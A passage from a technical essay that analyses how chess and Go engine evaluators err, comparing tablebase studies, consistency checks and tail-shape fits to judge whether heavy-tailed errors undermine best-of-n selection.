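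### How the choice of scale changes the verdict

Suppose an evaluator rates three drawn positions at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. On the value scale, these errors are nearly the same size. On the Lichess scale, they are about 800, 1,440 and 2,060 centipawns, so the largest is more than two and a half times the smallest. Likewise, a drop from +1,500 to +1,200 centipawns lowers the expected score only from 99.6% to 98.8%.

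Even the formal verdict can change. Suppose that in drawn positions the probability of a log-odds error above x is e^(−x), which is light-tailed. If we express the same estimates as plain odds, such as 99 to 1, the probability of odds above y is 1/y, which is heavy-tailed. On the value scale the errors are bounded. The evaluator ranks the positions in the same order every time, so best-of-n picks the same position on all three scales. (Monte Carlo tree search averages its estimates, so there the scale does matter.)

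Kwa and colleagues point out that rescaling can make a heavy-tailed reward light-tailed, but that this is safe only if the original number isn't what one actually wants. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. Doing the same for a stock-trading agent would penalize a huge loss no more than a small one. Chess is closer to the Atari case, because a win with an extra queen counts the same as a win with an extra pawn. The value scale therefore seems the right one for judging how serious an error is.

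Simpler changes of scale can also mislead. On 1 September 2026, the Stockfish developers updated the model that sets its displayed scores, so that a score of 78 centipawns was now shown as roughly 100. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), the patch changed only the display. A count of errors above 300 centipawns would still have risen, because it would now include errors previously shown as between about 234 and 300. Multiplying every error by a constant does not change the shape of the tail, so the update affects counts above a fixed threshold but not whether the tail is heavy.

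Converting centipawns to the value scale also distorts the estimates. Fluri and colleagues did this conversion for Stockfish and warned against comparing the results with Leela's. Stockfish's conversion gives a 100% chance of winning once the score is high enough, whereas Leela gives exactly +1 only when it has found a forced mate. The conversion pushes Stockfish's estimates to the ends of the scale and inflates its largest differences.

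### What strong selection leads to under a ceiling

With unbounded heavy-tailed errors, strict selection could end up no better than a random pick. Under a ceiling, the outcome depends on what sits just below the top. Suppose a share a of all candidates are true wins rated above 0.95, and a share b are false wins rated above 0.95. We draw n candidates independently and keep the one with the highest estimate. The sample contains at least one candidate above 0.95 with probability

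1 − (1 − a − b)^n

which tends to 1 as n grows. If ratings within the top band carry no further information, the winner is then a random member of the band, and the chance that it is truly won is

a / (a + b)

The limit doesn't depend on the number of candidates. If 2% of candidates are true wins above 0.95 and 0.02% are false wins above 0.95, the limit is 2/2.02, or 99%. A sample of 100 candidates has at least one in the band 87% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 practically always does, so adding more has practically no effect. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the errors either, except that each must be large enough to lift a position into the band.

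If ratings within the band do carry information, we can move the threshold up towards the ceiling and take the limit of the same fraction. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved the general result for language models that produce many answers and keep the one that a second model scores highest. Let π be the share of candidates that are correct, and let T(F) be the share of correct candidates that pass when the threshold lets through a share F of the incorrect ones. The success rate of best-of-n then tends to

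T′(0)π / (T′(0)π + 1 − π)

where T′(0) is the slope of the curve T at its strictest end. In our example, if half of all candidates are won, the threshold of 0.95 passes 4% of the won positions and 0.04% of the others. The slope is 100 and the limit is again 99%. There is one exception. If some true wins score higher than every false win, the limit is 100%. A search that gives +1 only to proven mates would meet this condition as long as some candidates are proven mates.

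The limit can also be much worse than the band as a whole suggests. If the 2% and 0.02% stay the same, but every false win is rated 0.999 and no true win is rated above 0.99, a single false win in the sample is enough to make the choice wrong. The success rate then peaks at about 95% with some 230 candidates and falls to 82% with 1,000 and 14% with 10,000. Dorner and colleagues showed that best-of-n can get worse with more samples only if the curve T is not concave, which means that at some point a stricter threshold removes true wins faster than false ones. They also proved that results from small samples can't determine the limit. For any number of samples already tested, there is a scoring function that matches the results almost exactly but whose success rate then falls towards 0%, and another whose success rate rises towards 100%. In one of their experiments on a school maths question,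 several verifiers gave nearly the same success rate up to three samples and then diverged.

The ratio also depends on how common true wins are, which varies between decisions. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied language models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. On harder problems, correct programs are rarer, so a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. When the researchers penalized each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

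In a lost position, none of the engine's moves leads to a true win, so a is zero and every top-rated candidate is a false win. If the rate of false wins is still 0.02%, 10,000 independent candidates include at least one with probability 1 − 0.9998^10,000, or about 86%. Choosing a false win does no harm there, since every move loses anyway. But the same calculation applies to a drawn position, where the engine may choose a false win that is actually a loss over a safe draw.

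The chance that a search goes wrong is not simply 86%, for two reasons. First, a search considers the opponent's replies, which can expose a false win before the engine chooses it. Second, positions in one search are not independent, because many of them share the same pawn structure or group of stones. Suppose the 10,000 positions form 100 clusters of 100, and the evaluator is right or wrong about each cluster as a whole. The average number of false wins per search is still two, but only about 2% of searches contain any, and those contain at least 100.

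### Errors over which positions?

These shares and curves all depend on the set of positions used to compute them, because an evaluator's error distribution differs from set to set. Four sets matter for game engines.

Self-play positions come from games that the engine plays against itself. KataGo trains on these positions but, as Wu explains, only on those from turns when it searched fully. We should expect errors to be smallest on self-play positions, because the network learned from them.

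Random legal positions are made by scattering pieces over the board within the rules, and most of them would never occur in a game. Fluri and colleagues needed positions without pawns for their rotation test. Such positions are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 random ones, with the same four pieces on each side. For their other tests they used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. A difference between the two sets of results could therefore come from the positions as well as the tests.

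In use, the evaluator mostly scores positions reached inside a search. During training, each of KataGo's full searches examines at least 600 positions, but the game then advances by only one move, so hardly any of those positions can become training data. Many of them arise after a move that neither side would actually play. The evaluator's estimates also guide the search, so they influence which positions it examines.

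Positions an opponent has steered towards may be rare in the other three sets. Fluri and colleagues imitated this steering with an evolutionary algorithm. It started from 1,000 random boards, kept those on which Leela's two estimates disagreed most, and swapped and moved pieces for up to 20 generations. The boards it examined showed fewer small disagreements than random sampling did, but more large ones. An opponent in a real game has less freedom than the algorithm because it must reach the position through legal moves against the engine, but it needs only one such position to win.

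### Tail shape and dependence on the region

An evaluator can do badly on one kind of position, such as fortresses, without making any extreme errors. Suppose it rates open positions at 0.6, and 60% of them are won and the rest drawn. It rates blocked positions at 0.7, but only 30% of those are won and the rest drawn. No error exceeds 0.7, and no position is rated above 0.95, so there are no false wins. If one candidate in 100 is blocked, the highest-rated of 10 has a true value of 0.57 on average, because the sample usually contains no blocked positions. The highest-rated of 500 is almost always blocked, and its true value averages 0.30. This extremal effect lowers the true value of the selected position without heavy-tailed errors.

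Suppose instead that an evaluator is accurate to within about 0.1, except that it rates one in 5,000 drawn positions at 0.99, and that these positions are scattered at random. The error tail is then heavy in the effective sense, but the Goodhart effect is regressional.

| | Errors alike in every region | Errors differ between regions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Light tail** | Small noise everywhere. The choice is slightly worse than its estimate. | Blocked positions overrated by 0.4 on average, with no error above 0.7. Extremal effect without a heavy tail. |
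| **Heavy tail** | Rare false wins scattered at random. Regressional effect with large errors, but no extremal effect. | Drawn fortresses rated 0.99, with small errors elsewhere. Heavy tail and extremal effect together. |

Majka and El-Mhamdi give a similar table for errors that depend on the true value. In the cases they worked out, this dependence changes the kind of outcome only when the error is heavy-tailed. The blocked positions show that light tails give less protection when the evaluator's accuracy changes abruptly at the edge of a region.

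The two properties are also easy to confuse in data. Suppose 99% of positions are open, with normal errors of standard deviation 0.05, and 1% are blocked, with normal errors of standard deviation 0.4. An error above 0.8, which is 16 standard deviations for open positions, then occurs about once in 4,400 positions overall. The combined distribution looks heavy-tailed, although the errors within each kind of position are normal. To distinguish this evaluator from one with scattered false wins, we would have to plot the errors separately for each kind of position, which requires knowing in advance which kinds to separate.

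## How often are engines wrong where the right answer is known?

In chess endings with few pieces, we can check an engine against the true value of a position. Programmers compute that value by retrograde analysis, which *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes as working backwards from the end. They start from the checkmates and go through every legal position, which is possible with few pieces but not for the full game. Any position they cannot mark as won or lost is a draw. The results are stored in tablebases, which cover every position with up to seven pieces, kings included. Eight-piece tablebases were under construction when Haque, Husna and colleagues summarised their tests of chess and Go engines in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*.

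A tablebase could give us the error of every estimate directly. The main chess studies counted wrong moves instead, which is easier to interpret but provides less information about the evaluator.

### Leela's mistakes with three, four and five pieces

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on nine endings. Three have three pieces, and in the other six each side has a king and one other piece, and either side may be winning. The researchers examined every legal position, counting mirror images once, and kept those in which the legal moves lead to at least two different results. Leela played one move from each. A move was a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow win counted as correct.

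The test compared two snapshots of Leela's network from the same training run. The weak one had received only 60 updates since random play and had a self-play rating of 1717 Elo. The strong one, rated 3062, was the best snapshot up to May 2021. Leela's network outputs a policy and a value estimate. Without search, Leela played the policy's most probable move, so the test involves the value estimate only when Leela searches.

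| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Mistakes without search | With 400 visits | With 1,600 visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
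| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 |

Across the six endings, the strong network made mistakes in 0.23% of positions without search and in about 4 positions per million with a search of 1,600 visits. With three pieces, it made five mistakes in 54,031 positions without search and none with 400 visits. The weak network made mistakes in 10% of the four-piece positions without search. Even with 1,600 visits, it made about 80,000 mistakes, more than the 47,581 the strong network made without search. The counts for 1,600 visits come from *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), the master's thesis behind the paper.

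An average error rate over a whole ending can hide a much higher rate in one type of position. In queen versus rook, the side with the queen usually wins, so draws are rare. Leela's policy went wrong in 2.01% of the drawn positions, compared with 0.15% of the won ones. Search reduced the rate in drawn positions to 0.03% with 400 visits and to about 0.001%, or a single position, with 1,600.

Some of the published error rates are unusable. For pawn against rook, the paper's rate for won positions rises from 0.20% without search to 0.41% with 400 visits. That would mean many thousands of mistakes, but the paper's own count for the whole ending is 196. The rates for pawn against queen look about 100 times too small. The counts in the table above agree with the averages in the thesis, so they are safer to use.

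Haque also tested a 1% sample of a harder ending (king, queen and rook against king and queen). The strong network's policy made mistakes in 1.86% of 830,716 positions. A search of 1,600 visits reduced this to 0.028%, about 65 times the rate in the four-piece endings with the same search. Some of the increase must come from the choice of ending, which Haque picked partly because it contains very long wins.

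### Mistakes cluster where positions are scarce

We might expect mistakes to become more common as the win gets longer. Haque and colleagues sorted the positions by "decision depth". In a won position, this is the number of half-moves to checkmate with best play. In a drawn position, it is the length of the longest loss that a wrong move would allow.

Without search, the error rate depended less on depth than on how many positions shared that depth. It was highest at depths with few positions, including some where the win takes only a few moves. Small groups give noisier rates, but noise would produce low rates as well as high ones. A natural explanation is that training included few such positions. The researchers didn't test this, since they counted positions in the tablebase and not in the training games. They left that comparison for future work.

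With search, the number of positions at a given depth no longer predicted the error rate. In queen against rook, a search of 400 visits removed every mistake at shallow depths, no matter how bad the policy had been there, and left only some at greater depths. A few shallow mistakes survived in two other endings.

### When search overturns a correct move

The policy's influence on Leela's search shrinks as visits accumulate, so in a long search the evaluator's estimates determine the move. Haque and colleagues examined four positions in detail. The table gives the evaluator's estimate of the position after each move, with the policy's probability for that move in brackets.

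| Ending | Winning move | Drawing move | When search finds the win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen against queen, mate in 3 | 0.35 (9.7%) | 0.01 (10.7%) | After a few visits |
| Pawn against rook | 0.85 (28%) | 0.91 (32%) | About 12,000 visits |
| Queen against queen, 23 half-moves to mate | 0.27 (7.3%) | 0.28 (7.0%) | Between 400 and 800 visits |
| Pawn against pawn | 0.11 (35.6%) | 0.15 (34.8%) | About 2,700 visits |

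In the mate in three, the policy slightly preferred a queen move that only draws. The evaluator corrected this almost at once. Its estimate for the winning move was 0.65 too low, but the search only needed the moves ranked in the right order.

In the pawn-against-rook position, White's pawn is one step from promotion and the black rook is giving check. Two king moves win and a third draws. The evaluator rated the drawing move at 0.91, close to the score for a win, and the winning moves at 0.85 and 0.39. This is the optimizer's curse with three options, because the move with the highest estimate was the only one with a large positive error. The drawing move kept the best average for about 6,000 visits.

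In the other two positions, the policy's first choice was right, but the search replaced it with a mistake. In the second queen ending, Leela chose wrongly with 400 visits and correctly with 800, because the evaluator rated the later positions in the winning line more accurately than the earlier ones. In the pawn ending, both sides promote and White then wins with a series of queen checks. The evaluator rated the start of this line as close to a draw, and gave it more than 0.99 only after the checks had begun. The search reached those positions at about 2,200 visits and had changed its move by 2,700 visits.

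In both cases, the evaluator overrated the draw by only 0.28 or 0.15 but underrated the win by 0.73 or 0.89, so Leela's mistakes came mainly from underrating the win. A large underestimate is harmless when many moves are equally good, because Leela can play another one, but it loses half a point when only one move wins.

Such reversals are rare in absolute terms. Haque lists 19 four-piece positions in which the policy was right but the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 visits were all wrong, about a fifth of the 89 mistakes that remained at 1,600 visits. The five-piece sample contains another 27 such positions. In one of them, Leela had the right move for the first 36 visits, then selected drawing moves until visit 80,187, when it switched to a winning move.

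### Stockfish and Leela on the same endings

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, compares the two engines on 17 endings with three to five pieces, using 1% samples for the five-piece ones. Without search, Stockfish 15.1 made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones. Leela's rates were 1.32% and 1.07%. Leela did better in most of the four-piece endings, and Stockfish in most of the five-piece ones. The researchers also tested both engines with a 400-position search on some of the endings where their results had differed most. Both improved greatly, and the gap narrowed.

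Stockfish has no policy network, so without search it presumably chose moves by comparing its evaluations of the positions they led to. That would make its figures a more direct test of an evaluator than Leela's. But the researchers set both engines to 2850 Elo to make the comparison fair, and Stockfish can weaken its play by sometimes deliberately choosing an inferior move, so some of its mistakes may have nothing to do with its evaluator. Leela's error rates were also several times higher than in the earlier study for the endings that both covered. In queen against queen, for example, Leela's policy was wrong in about 1% of positions instead of 0.15%.

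Stockfish's error rate also varied with features of the position, and the same feature could accompany more errors in one ending and fewer in another. When White is winning with a queen and rook against a pawn, Sadmine and colleagues' figures imply that Stockfish went wrong in about 0.39% of positions where White was attacking the pawn and 0.08% of those where the pawn was safe. With only a rook against the pawn, the rates were 1.2% where White was attacking the pawn and 4.5% where it was safe.

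The same study contains the only figures that bear on the size of the errors. It gives the average centipawn loss, meaning how much value the wrong move gave up, for four-piece positions that exactly one engine misplayed. The mean was −408 (standard deviation 1,739) where only Leela went wrong and +282 (standard deviation 1,476) where only Stockfish did.

If every loss has the same sign, a standard deviation four or five times the mean implies that most losses were small and a few were very large. (In an exponential distribution, the mean and the standard deviation are equal.) A few forced mates could produce these numbers without a heavy tail, because engines and analysis tools often convert a forced mate into an arbitrary large score. If 4% of the wrong moves lost 9,000 centipawns for this reason and the rest lost nothing, the distribution would have only two values, with a mean of 360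 and a standard deviation of about 1,760.

The two means also have opposite signs, which suggests that individual losses may have been positive in some positions and negative in others. In that case, even a normal distribution could have this mean and spread. The positions were selected because one engine had failed in them, so they can't represent the evaluator's errors in general. To settle the question, we would need the full list of losses on the value scale.

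### Wrong moves and wrong estimates

A count of wrong moves can't replace such a list. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) notes that an evaluator off by the same amount everywhere would look inaccurate but still choose perfect moves. Conversely, a tiny error can reverse the order of two moves rated almost equally. The tablebase studies also left out lost positions, where no move can be a mistake but the evaluator can overestimate the most.

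To measure value errors over a whole game, we have to turn to much simpler games. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained small AlphaZero networks on noughts and crosses and compared the value estimate for every legal position with the true value. With search, the program played optimally, yet the distribution of squared errors had a bump above 1 and another above 3.5, close to the maximum of 4. Errors near the maximum occurred where the network rated a lost position as a near-certain win, or a won position as a near-certain loss. Judging from the paper's figures, about 4% of positions had a squared error above 3, which is an error of more than 1.7 out of a possible 2.

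Normally distributed noise would not produce a second bump near the maximum. But the large errors were concentrated in positions that the network had seen rarely or never in training, and they almost disappeared when the researchers started the training games from random positions. The heavy tail therefore depended largely on which positions the training covered. Grupen and colleagues then made AlphaZero play the move it rated worst throughout 100,000 games of a larger, four-by-four version. They found more than 10,000 late positions that three separately trained networks all misjudged badly, so the errors were not just due to chance in one training run.

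Such errors can worsen a game's result even when the engine searches. Boige and colleagues trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and a small version of the board game Hex, where exact solvers supply the true values. They trained a second evaluator by labelling each position with the best estimate one move ahead, instead of the final result of the game. Its estimates were more accurate on average than AlphaZero's, even when AlphaZero's training games used 512 visits per move. This may be partly because AlphaZero's labels reflect both players' later mistakes. When the researchers put the second evaluator into AlphaZero's search and changed nothing else, the program gave up fewer wins and draws against a perfect opponent at every search budget they tried. They report only average errors, so their results don't show the shape of the error distribution's tail.

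It is also unclear how far the low error rates in chess endings apply elsewhere. Most positions in a tablebase would never occur in a real game, yet they count as much as those that would. With four pieces there are few plans to consider, and a short search often reaches a position that the evaluator judges easily. The 2021 counts may also overstate the mistakes of current versions, since Leela's newer network BT4, a transformer, plays at grandmaster level with no search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

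*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) found far higher error rates in other solved games. In Connect Four, AlphaZero with search matched the solver on 78.5% of moves, though this test was stricter than the chess one because it counted a slower win as a mismatch. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid together with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top left corner loses. The Chomp test did not penalize slower wins. On square grids, which have a simple winning strategy, AlphaZero played every won position in the sample games correctly. On a 10 by 11 grid, it kept the win on only 47% of its moves from won positions.

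## What shape is the tail where the right answer is unknown?

Most chess positions have too many pieces for a tablebase, so nobody can look up an evaluator's error in them. Fluri and colleagues instead used the consistency checks mentioned earlier, in which an engine rates two positions that must have the same value. If the ratings differ, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

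In the notation used earlier, the two estimates are V + X₁ and V + X₂, where V is the true value they share. Their difference is X₁ − X₂, so the unknown V cancels, as does any error common to both estimates.

### Four checks on Leela

The researchers ran four checks on Leela Chess Zero:

- Board transformations. Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board can't change a position's value. The researchers applied seven transformations to each position and recorded the largest difference.
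- Position mirroring. White gets Black's set-up and the reverse, and the other side is to move.
- Forced moves. When a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the value.
- Recommended moves. The rating should stay about the same after Leela's own preferred move.

The first check used the 200,000 random pawnless positions described earlier, and the other three used the 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Leela searched 400 nodes (positions) for each rating, which is enough for superhuman play. Its settings were almost fully deterministic, so chance can't explain the differences.

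The recommended-move check still works when the recommended move is a blunder, even though the true value drops after one. Leela's rating of a position is its rating of the best move there, so the ratings before and after the move both estimate the position after it. In one master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allows mate. After the researchers played the move, Leela put the chance at 0%, which showed that the earlier rating was wrong.

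| Check | Above 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Two ratings almost never differed by more than 1. On a scale from −1 to 1, a gap that large is possible only if one rating favours White and the other Black. Leela's large disagreements are mostly about whether an advantage is enough to win, and rarely about which side has it.

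### How fast the differences thin out

Fluri and colleagues did not fit a curve to these figures. The next table is calculated from their published percentages for recommended moves. Each curve is fitted to the share above 0.05 and then used to predict the other shares.

| Difference above | Observed | Normal | Exponential | Power of −2.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
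| 0.1 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.03% | 0.22% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | practically never | 1 in 13 million | 0.03% |
| 0.75 | 0.01% | practically never | 1 in 45 billion | 0.01% |

The normal curve does not fit at all. The exponential, which marks the boundary between light and heavy tails, is too high at 0.1 but about 7 times too low at 0.25 and several thousand times too low at 0.5. A power law fits well over the whole range, so these differences are heavy-tailed in the effective sense.

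The exponent is less certain than it looks from the fit. The published percentages have only one or two digits, so 0.01% of 400,000 positions could be anywhere from 20 to 60. Some small differences also aren't errors, because a rating should drift slightly as the game gets closer to its end. But no rounding of the percentages could make an exponential fit the data.

The tail for board transformations steepens at larger differences, so no single power law fits it. The share of positions above the threshold falls with an exponent of about 1.7 between 0.05 and 0.1, then about 2.5, 2.7 and 3.7 between successive thresholds. Some steepening is eventually unavoidable because the scale has a maximum. The tail is still far heavier than an exponential one, which would put about one position in 9 million above 0.5 instead of the observed 0.09%. Taking the largest of several differences inflates the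 figures in this row somewhat.

All of these ratings come after a search. Fluri and colleagues also repeated the recommended-move check with a single node, where Leela does no real search and its ratings are close to the evaluator's.

| Difference above | 1 node | 100 nodes | 400 nodes | 3,200 nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 53.9% | 31.5% | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 32.9% | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
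| 0.25 | 11.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.07% | 0.03% | <0.01% |
| 0.75 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

With one node, 3.2% of the pairs differ by more than 0.5, about a hundred times as many as with 400 nodes. No single power fits the one-node column. An exponential doesn't fit either, because its share would halve over a fixed distance, and in this column that distance grows from 0.07 for the smallest differences to 0.2 for the largest. The evaluator's own differences therefore seem to have a heavier tail than an exponential but a lighter one than a power law. But with one node, Leela recommends whatever move its policy prefers. If that move is a blunder, the rating should drop, and the difference isn't an evaluator error.

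Going from 400 nodes to 3,200 cut the failures by a factor of 3 at the lowest threshold and by about 6.6 at 0.25. The contrast was even greater for the first hundred nodes, which removed about 98% of the differences above 0.5 but fewer than half of those above 0.05.

### The same checks on Stockfish

Fluri and colleagues gave Stockfish 15.1 about 81,000 nodes per position, enough to score evenly against Leela over at least 1,000 games. For recommended moves, its two ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 5.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 1.1%. As explained earlier, the conversion from centipawns inflates Stockfish's largest differences, so these figures are weak evidence of whether its tail is heavier than Leela's. In the board-transformation check, almost a quarter of the differences above 0.05 were also above 0.5, yet fewer than 0.01% of positions differed by more than 1. We would expect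 roughly this pattern if Stockfish sometimes scores one version of a position as a draw and the other as a win.

Stockfish 15.1 could also run with an older evaluator written by hand. It needed 4.1 million nodes to match Leela, and with that much search it was more consistent than the neural network, with 0.2% of recommended moves above 0.5. When the researchers cut it to 81,000 nodes, the figure rose to 1.2%, about the same as the network's. On board transformations it was worse than the network, at 6.9% against 1.8%. The extra search seems to have produced most of the older evaluator's consistency.

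Even a large disagreement between two Stockfish scores may have little to do with the evaluator. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier study that had found many such disagreements. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, Stockfish 15 gave White +0.66 at depth 20. When the colours were swapped, it gave the same side, now Black, an advantage of 2.17. At depth 21 the two scores agreed again. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, the researchers always found a depth beyond which the disagreements stopped.

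They traced most of the discrepancies to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Transforming the board changes this order and therefore what the search examines before it stops. At least one of the two scores is still wrong, but the error arises in the search.

The results of this study depended heavily on the kind of position. The original data included random positions, endings and mate problems. At depth 10, about 10% of the colour-swapped pairs failed the loosest test, meaning their scores differed by more than 100 centipawns and by more than half their combined size. Among the positions from real games, only about 1% failed. Martin and colleagues then took 21,000 positions from Lichess games and reflected them left to right. At depth 20, almost none of these pairs had scores that differed by more than 30 centipawns.

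### What a difference can't reveal

Consistency checks only put a lower bound on error because shared errors cancel. An evaluator that overrates every fortress by 0.9 would still pass the rotation check. The checks are worst at finding mistakes that come from a general misunderstanding, and an extremal Goodhart effect would depend on those mistakes.

If the errors that two estimates don't share are independent and heavy-tailed, a large difference between the estimates usually comes from a large error in only one of them. These errors then exceed 0.5 in a single estimate about half as often as two estimates differ by more than 0.5.

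Absolute differences also hide the sign of the error, and choosing the highest estimate selects only for overestimates. This matters less in a two-player game, where an underestimate for one player is an overestimate for the other. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) gives an example in which the player to move has a forced mate. Without search, Leela's network gave that player a 1.4% chance of winning and a 96.0% chance of losing, a value of about −0.95 when the true value is +1. The error of −1.95 is nearly the largest possible. For the opponent it is an overestimate of 1.95, so an engine playing that side could head for this position as an almost certain win. After the mating move, the network gave a 99.8% chance of winning, so one more move of search exposes the mistake. A single puzzle doesn't show how often this happens.

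Calibration compares ratings with actual results, so it catches shared errors, but only on average. For the September 2026 update of Stockfish's displayed scores, the developers fitted a model to 109 million positions from about two million games, according to Next Chess Move. The fitted draw rate at a score of 0.00 was 98.7% for one typical amount of material. We can't read the other 1.3% as a rate of large errors, because some of those positions may have been true draws in which one side later went wrong. The ambiguity is worse at other scores, because a group of positions rated 0.9 that scores 0.9 on average could consist of nearly won positions or of 95% wins and 5% losses.

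### Normal errors with different spreads

The heavy tail in Leela's figures could also come from normal errors with different spreads, as in the earlier example of open and blocked positions. Suppose each difference D is normal with mean zero, but its standard deviation σ varies from position to position. If a share wᵢ of positions has the standard deviation σᵢ, then

P(|D| > x) = Σ wᵢ × 2(1 − Φ(x/σᵢ))

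where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal. As x grows, the terms with a small σᵢ vanish first, and the noisiest group ends up supplying the whole tail, however small it is.

Three groups of positions are enough to reproduce Leela's figures for recommended moves, if 5% of positions have a standard deviation of 0.115, 0.12% have 0.4, and the rest have 0.0365. The formula then gives 19.6% above 0.05, 2.6% above 0.1, 0.21% above 0.25, 0.025% above 0.5 and 0.007% above 0.75. After rounding, these match the published figures except for the first, which is off by 0.1 percentage points. The published table therefore can't rule out this structure, but the match doesn't show that Leela's errors have it, since five adjustable numbers can easily fit five percentages. In this example, more than 99% of the differences above 0.5 come from the 0.12% of positions in the noisiest group.

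A general formula lies behind the example. For any mixture of this kind,

E[D⁴] / E[D²]² = 3 × E[σ⁴] / E[σ²]²

The left side measures how much of the spread comes from extreme values. It equals 3 for a single normal distribution and exceeds 3 whenever σ varies. In the three-group example, it is about 28. A mixture can even have a tail that approaches a power law. If 1/σ² follows a gamma distribution, the differences follow Student's t-distribution, which is formally heavy-tailed.

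The two explanations imply different remedies. If every position carries the same small risk of a huge error, an engine can do little except check each high rating with more search. If the noise comes from particular positions and the engine can recognise them, it can shrink their estimates further, as Smith and Winkler recommend.

Go provides some direct evidence of mixing. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, trained a network on the 9 by 9 board that also rates each legal move separately. They had no true values, so for every legal move in 8,192 opening positions, they compared the move's rating with the evaluator's rating of the position it leads to. They describe the pooled differences as a mixture of distributions with different spreads. After they centred and rescaled the differences within each position, the bulk was approximately normal, but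 the tails were still heavier than a normal distribution's. Unequal noise between positions thus seems to explain only part of the tail. Ratings of moves in the same position may also differ in how noisy they are, so some of the remaining excess could be mixing too. Like the chess checks, this comparison misses any error that both ratings share.

How often a position occurs in training could determine its noise level. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero networks of many sizes on several games, including Connect Four, and ranked the positions by how often they came up. Frequency was roughly inversely proportional to rank, so a few positions came up very often and most hardly ever did. In Connect Four, where a solver supplies the true values, the average squared error tended to rise with rank. The rare positions were easier, since they come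 late in the game and took the solver far less time, but the networks still did worse on them, presumably because they had seen them so seldom. With frequencies this unequal, we should expect the spread of errors to vary greatly between positions. Neumann and Gros averaged the errors at each rank, so their results don't show whether errors at a given rank are normally distributed.

### Do the large errors lie close together?

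Fluri and colleagues' evolutionary search suggests that large errors are not scattered at random. The search bred new boards from those on which Leela's ratings disagreed most, and the offspring would have been no worse than other boards if the errors were random. With 1,600 nodes per rating and about 50,000 boards per run, 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3% of the boards in three runs had differences above 0.5, compared with 0.05% of random boards. Differences above 0.75 were between eight and twenty times as common as among random boards.

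This suggests that large errors cluster among similar positions, as an extremal effect requires. But some of the failures may be near-copies of others, because the algorithm sometimes altered a board only by turning or flipping it. The shortage of small disagreements mentioned earlier (about 9% of boards above 0.05, against 15% of random ones) may have arisen partly because the algorithm tested only half-turns of the board, while the main check allowed seven transformations.

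In Go, some misjudged positions share a recognisable pattern. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which Black must save a group of stones. The solution involves ishinoshita, a rare manoeuvre in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures the stones that took them. The study calls the network's estimates for some positions "completely opposite" and lists one position that the network rated at 0.99 for White. It suggests that the pattern was too rare in the training data. This is a single hard problem from a book, but the explanation agrees with the results from Connect Four.

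Grupen and colleagues worked with solved games, so they could check whether disagreement between equivalent positions is related to true error. They found that AlphaZero's value estimates for noughts and crosses changed when they rotated or reflected the board or swapped the two players' pieces. They then modified the training so that, for each position, the program rated several equivalent versions and added to the training data the one whose rating differed most from the original's. The program also used the value estimates to choose some of the moves in the training games, so that the policy and the evaluator would be less likely to contradict each other. In ordinary AlphaZero, which lacks this safeguard, the policy often picked a winning move in positions that the evaluator rated as lost.

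With both changes, the share of positions with a squared error above 3 fell from about 4% to 0.6%. In Connect Four, the researchers collected more than 50,000 late positions that AlphaZero badly misjudged, and on these the average squared error fell from 2.36 to 1.29. Some of the improvement may come from having more training data, but it would be surprising for picking the most inconsistent versions to help if disagreement were unrelated to true error. The evaluator is still unreliable on these positions, since an average squared error of 1.29 is equivalent to being off by more than 1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

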